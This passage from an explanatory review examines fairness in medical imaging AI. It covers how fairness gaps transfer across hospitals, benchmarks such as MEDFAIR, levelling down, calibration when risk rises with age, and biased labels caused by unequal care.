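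### Choosing a model before seeing the new hospital

Developers usually have to choose a model before they have data from the hospital that will use it. Yang and colleagues therefore compared eight selection rules that need only data from the original hospital. They first discarded models whose overall AUC was more than 5% below that of the best model with standard training. They then compared the model selected by each rule with the model that was fairest on the outside data, across 42 combinations of dataset, label and attribute.

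Choosing the network whose features contained the least information about the attribute led to smaller fairness gaps outside Boston, on average, than choosing the network with the smallest gap in Boston. The researchers also compared training methods, taking from each the network with the smallest gap in Boston. The network trained with DANN had the smallest average gap on the outside data.

This is some of the best evidence that removing an attribute can help outside an artificial benchmark, but the published P-values make it look stronger than it is. The P-value for the first comparison is about 10⁻⁹⁴, which a rank test on 42 results per rule could not produce. The test apparently used the study's 1,000 random resamples of those results, and more resamples would make the P-value smaller without adding evidence. Another weakness is that the outcome was the size of the gap, which can be small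 because a network does equally badly for everyone. The limit on AUC reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

### Several things change at once

A benchmark such as CIFAR-10S changes only how often each class occurs in colour or grey. If hospitals differed only in how often each diagnosis occurs in each patient group, a model that satisfied equalised odds in one hospital would satisfy it in all of them.

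In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) tested whether real shifts are this simple. They drew a causal graph for each task, with a variable for the site. An arrow from the site to another variable means that changing sites directly affects that variable. To test for an arrow to the diagnosis, for instance, they weighted patients so that age and sex had the same distribution at both sites, then checked whether the diagnoses still differed.

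Their first model identified skin conditions from photographs and came from 12,024 American cases. On new cases from the same service, the largest difference in accuracy between age bands was 1.05 points. On 1,843 cases from Colombia, it was 12.86 points. The tests found that the site affected all three parts of the graph:

- The Colombian patients were older.
- Some conditions were more or less common even among patients of the same age and sex.
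- The images differed even for patients with the same condition, age and sex. In one group of older women, the typical case had five photographs in Colombia and three in the United States.

The second model predicted which intensive-care patients would stay longer than three days. The researchers trained it on data from general intensive-care units and tested it on specialised heart units at the same Boston medical centre. Its accuracy differed by about seven points between age bands in both settings. The researchers then adjusted its predictions to satisfy equalised odds across age bands in the general units. This reduced the difference in accuracy to 0.8 points in those units but increased it to 11.4 points in the heart units, where the model was going to be used. The gap in equalised odds in the heart units also rose, from 5 to 16 points.

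The tests depend on the researchers' causal graphs, which they describe as illustrative, and on the variables in the records. For example, the intensive-care data didn't include the reason for admission, which probably influenced all the other variables. But Yang and colleagues, who used different tests, also found that disease rates and images differed between hospitals. A benchmark that changes only the link between attribute and label would therefore leave much of the problem untested.

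### Eleven algorithms compared

*MEDFAIR* (Zong, Yang and Hospedales, 2022) compared eleven algorithms on ten medical datasets, including X-rays, brain scans and photographs of skin, by training more than 7,000 models. The algorithms included standard training and several methods from earlier sections: resampling, group DRO, domain-independent training, *EnD* and the adversarial method from *Learning Not to Learn*.

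The researchers ranked the algorithms by overall AUC, by the AUC of the worst-off demographic group and by the gap between the best-off and worst-off groups. SWAD, which averages a network's weights during training and uses no attribute labels, ranked first on the first two measures. But no algorithm, including SWAD, was significantly better than standard training, either on data from the same source or on data from another one.

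The rule for choosing the final model mattered more. With standard training alone, choosing models by the AUC of the worst-off demographic group rather than by overall performance significantly improved that AUC without significantly reducing overall AUC.

MEDFAIR's results can be reconciled with the success of DANN and group DRO in Boston, because the two studies measured different things. AUC within a demographic group depends only on how the model ranks the members of that group. Adding the same amount to every young patient's score makes the model miss fewer ill ones and raise more false alarms, but it doesn't change the AUC for young patients. A correction can therefore close a gap in missed diagnoses without closing a gap in AUC. MEDFAIR found no winner, but the methods may still differ in quality, since some of its datasets were small and it tested transfer to another source on only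 two pairs of datasets.

More recent papers differ in how many datasets they test on. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) combined a network with a small classifier made of decision trees, and used active learning, in which a program selects the most useful additional training cases. The combination gave the largest reduction in bias across sex, age and race, on the original data and on outside data, using CheXpert and MIMIC. These are the two most heavily studied collections, so the result needs repeating on others. *FairMedFM* (2024) extended benchmarking to 20 foundation models, which are large models pretrained on broad data, and 17 datasets. Some new methods are still tested on only one collection. *Representation Disentanglement for Fair Chest X-Ray Diagnosis* (2026), for instance, measured fairness across eight combinations of sex, ethnicity and age on CheXpert.

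Reviews of medical AI more generally show that researchers rarely test fairness outside the laboratory. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) covers 78 studies. Only 27 tested their model at a centre that had not supplied training data, where accuracy fell by a median of 6.4 points. Eleven checked fairness across groups of mothers or pregnancies, and five of those found significant accuracy gaps of more than five points. None tested a correction on patients who arrived after its design was fixed. The review *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* reports that specificity (the share of healthy people whom a model correctly clears) fell by up to 24% at outside sites.

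### Levelling down

A smaller gap helps patients only if someone gets better care. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, use the example of a model that predicts lung cancer and misses more cases in Black patients than in white ones. Suppose it predicts 60 of every 100 cancers in Black patients and 80 of every 100 in white patients. The hospital lowers the threshold for follow-up care for Black patients, and the model now predicts 70 of every 100 but also raises more false alarms. If lowering the threshold further would cause too many false alarms, the only way left to equalise the rates is to miss ten more cancers per 100 in white patients, which doesn't help any Black patient.

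Mittelstadt and colleagues explain why algorithms tend towards this solution. True-positive rates can be equal whether they are high or low, and a typical method searches for the most accurate model that makes them equal. It loses the least accuracy by changing the predictions the model is least confident about, in both demographic groups. This raises the true-positive rate in one group and lowers it in the other. Raising only the lower rate would mean changing more confident predictions, which would reduce accuracy more.

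*Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2022) compared nine methods on the Boston and Stanford data. Three of them added a penalty for violating equalised odds. When the penalty was strong enough to close the gaps between groups, the AUC fell and calibration worsened for every demographic group. None of the nine methods did better for the worst-off group than showing the network each demographic group equally often.

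Researchers can detect levelling down by reporting each demographic group's error rate before and after the correction, as well as the gap between groups. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose replacing equality with a minimum standard, such as requiring the model to recognise at least 75% of cancers in every group. Zong and colleagues suggest that the right aim depends on the decision. When a hospital has few intensive-care beds, giving one to a patient leaves fewer for others, so equal treatment may take priority. A correct diagnosis takes nothing from other patients, so the aim should be to help the worst-off group as much as possible.

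### When risk really rises with age

Suppose a network looks for a sign that appears on 80% of X-rays with an enlarged heart and on 20% of the others, at any age. The sign is four times as likely if the heart is enlarged, so by Bayes' rule,

odds of an enlarged heart given the sign = 4 × odds before the X-ray.

In a uniform population, half of the patients in each age band have an enlarged heart. The odds before the X-ray are 1 to 1, so the odds after seeing the sign are 4 to 1, which is a risk of 80%. A model calibrated for this population predicts an 80% risk for every patient with the sign.

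In Boston, 6.8% of the images of the youngest adults show an enlarged heart, so the odds are 0.068 / 0.932, or about 0.073. The sign multiplies these odds by four, to 0.29, which is a risk of 23%. For the oldest patients, 22.9% of whose images show an enlarged heart, the same calculation gives 54%. Developers might notice that the model overstates the risk and recalibrate it to the overall rate in Boston, 14.9%, without using age. The model would then give a risk of 41% for everyone with the sign.

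| Patients with the sign | Actual risk | Calibrated for the uniform population | Recalibrated to the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–40 | 23% | 80% | 41% |
| Aged 80–100 | 54% | 80% | 41% |

The recalibrated model overestimates risk for young patients and underestimates it for old ones. Only a model that uses age, whether from the image or from the patient's record, can estimate risk accurately for both groups.

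Accurate risks can still produce a large fairness gap. If the hospital follows up every patient with a predicted risk above 50%, the age-aware model flags old patients with the sign and no young ones, so it catches 80% of enlarged hearts in the old and none in the young. This gap comes from the threshold, so the hospital can remove it and keep the risks accurate. With a threshold of 20%, the model flags everyone with the sign and satisfies equalised odds exactly.

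Parikh and colleagues show that a model whose features contain no information about age must flag the same share of patients in both age bands. Its error rates in the two bands must then add up to at least the difference in prevalence, here 22.9 − 6.8 = 16.1 percentage points. For example, a model that flagged exactly the 6.8% of young patients who have an enlarged heart could flag only 6.8% of old patients, so it would miss an enlarged heart in at least 16.1% of all old patients.

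Their experiments are less discouraging than the theory. They removed half of the ill women from the Stanford data and trained networks to recognise cardiomegaly. Standard training gave an equalised-odds gap of 9 points between men and women. Reducing the information about sex in the features lowered the gap to 5 points, and doing so separately within each class lowered it to 1 point. Overall AUC fell only from 0.85 to 0.84. But the difference in precision grew from 9 points to 17 with the first method and 15 with the second, and calibration also became less equal. On Dutch census data, where the removal was more complete, removing the attribute raised the equalised-odds gap from 5 to 31 points.

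A classifier could still predict sex from the X-ray networks' features with an AUC above 0.6. Parikh and colleagues conclude that standard networks encode more about patients than the diagnosis requires, and that developers should remove only the excess. This fits the results of Yang and colleagues, whose best selection rule was to choose the network that encoded the least information about the attribute, among those that were still accurate.

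### When the correlation reflects unequal care

The same calculation can do harm if the recorded rates are wrong. Suppose 20% of the patients in each of two demographic groups, A and B, have a disease, but doctors miss half of the cases in B. Of every 100 patients in B, 32 have the sign and 16 of those are ill, but the records list only eight as ill. A model that uses the attribute learns a risk of 50% for patients with the sign in A and 25% for those in B, although the true risk is 50% in both. Patients in B would then be less likely to get the follow-up that might correct the records.

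If the demographic groups were equally large, a model that ignored the attribute would predict 37.5% for both. This is still too low, because ignoring the attribute doesn't restore the missing diagnoses, but the model would no longer give equally ill people different risks. Mittelstadt and colleagues mention a real case with a similar cause. Patient triage systems used the cost of past care as a stand-in for illness, so they underestimated the needs of people from ethnic minorities who had had less access to care.

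Unequal care can be as widespread as a biological difference, so a correlation that appears in many hospitals isn't necessarily legitimate. In Boston, 13.4% of Black patients' images are labelled "effusion", compared with 24.0% of white patients' images. At Stanford, the figures are 31.7% and 39.4%. Black patients might have effusions less often, have X-rays for different reasons, or have their effusions missed more often. Finding a gap in the same direction at both hospitals doesn't show which explanation is right.

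### What evidence a hospital would need

A hospital first needs better labels than the ones in these collections. A program extracted the MIMIC labels from radiologists' written reports. Zhang and colleagues cite an evaluation in which the program's "No Finding" labels scored only 54.3% on F1, a measure that combines precision with the true-positive rate. Specialists who don't know a patient's age or race could re-read a random sample of X-rays, including those with no recorded disease. If the difference between demographic groups disappeared with the new labels, it came from the original ones.

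Re-reading cannot reveal a disease that is invisible on the X-ray, so the hospital would also need to give some patients a more reliable test, such as an ultrasound scan of the heart. A fairly small sample could be enough to measure a large difference. With 500 patients in each age band, the 16-point difference in cardiomegaly would have a standard error of about two points, but the same sample would be too small to detect the 0.6-point difference in pneumothorax in Boston. Later records can also help. If patients whom doctors had declared healthy returned with the disease more often in B than in A, doctors had probably missed more cases in B.

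Even if every diagnosis were accurate, the data would still depend on who gets an X-ray. If people in B see a doctor only when they are very ill, the disease will look more common and more severe among them than it is. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, show that no test on the selected patients can detect such errors without an assumption about how the selection works. The hospital would need outside information, such as referral records, waiting times, insurance status or a survey of people who never came.

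Pfohl and colleagues also warn against drawing strong conclusions from unequal accuracy. Even the best possible model will usually be more accurate for some demographic groups than for others, because their cases differ in difficulty. If the same findings imply the same risk in two groups, the hospital can weight the patients so that both groups have the same mix of findings, then compare accuracy again. If the gap disappears, the mix of cases explains it; otherwise it needs another explanation.

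Yang and colleagues note that race may affect disease indirectly, for example through income, and that this effect can vary between places and over time. They leave whoever deploys the model to decide whether it should use race as a proxy for such causes. Schrouff and colleagues recommend collecting data early from the places where a model will be used, and running it there at first without letting it influence care. In 2024, Yang and colleagues pointed out that the US Food and Drug Administration did not require such models to be tested at outside hospitals before approval, so a hospital could not assume that an approved model had been tested this way.
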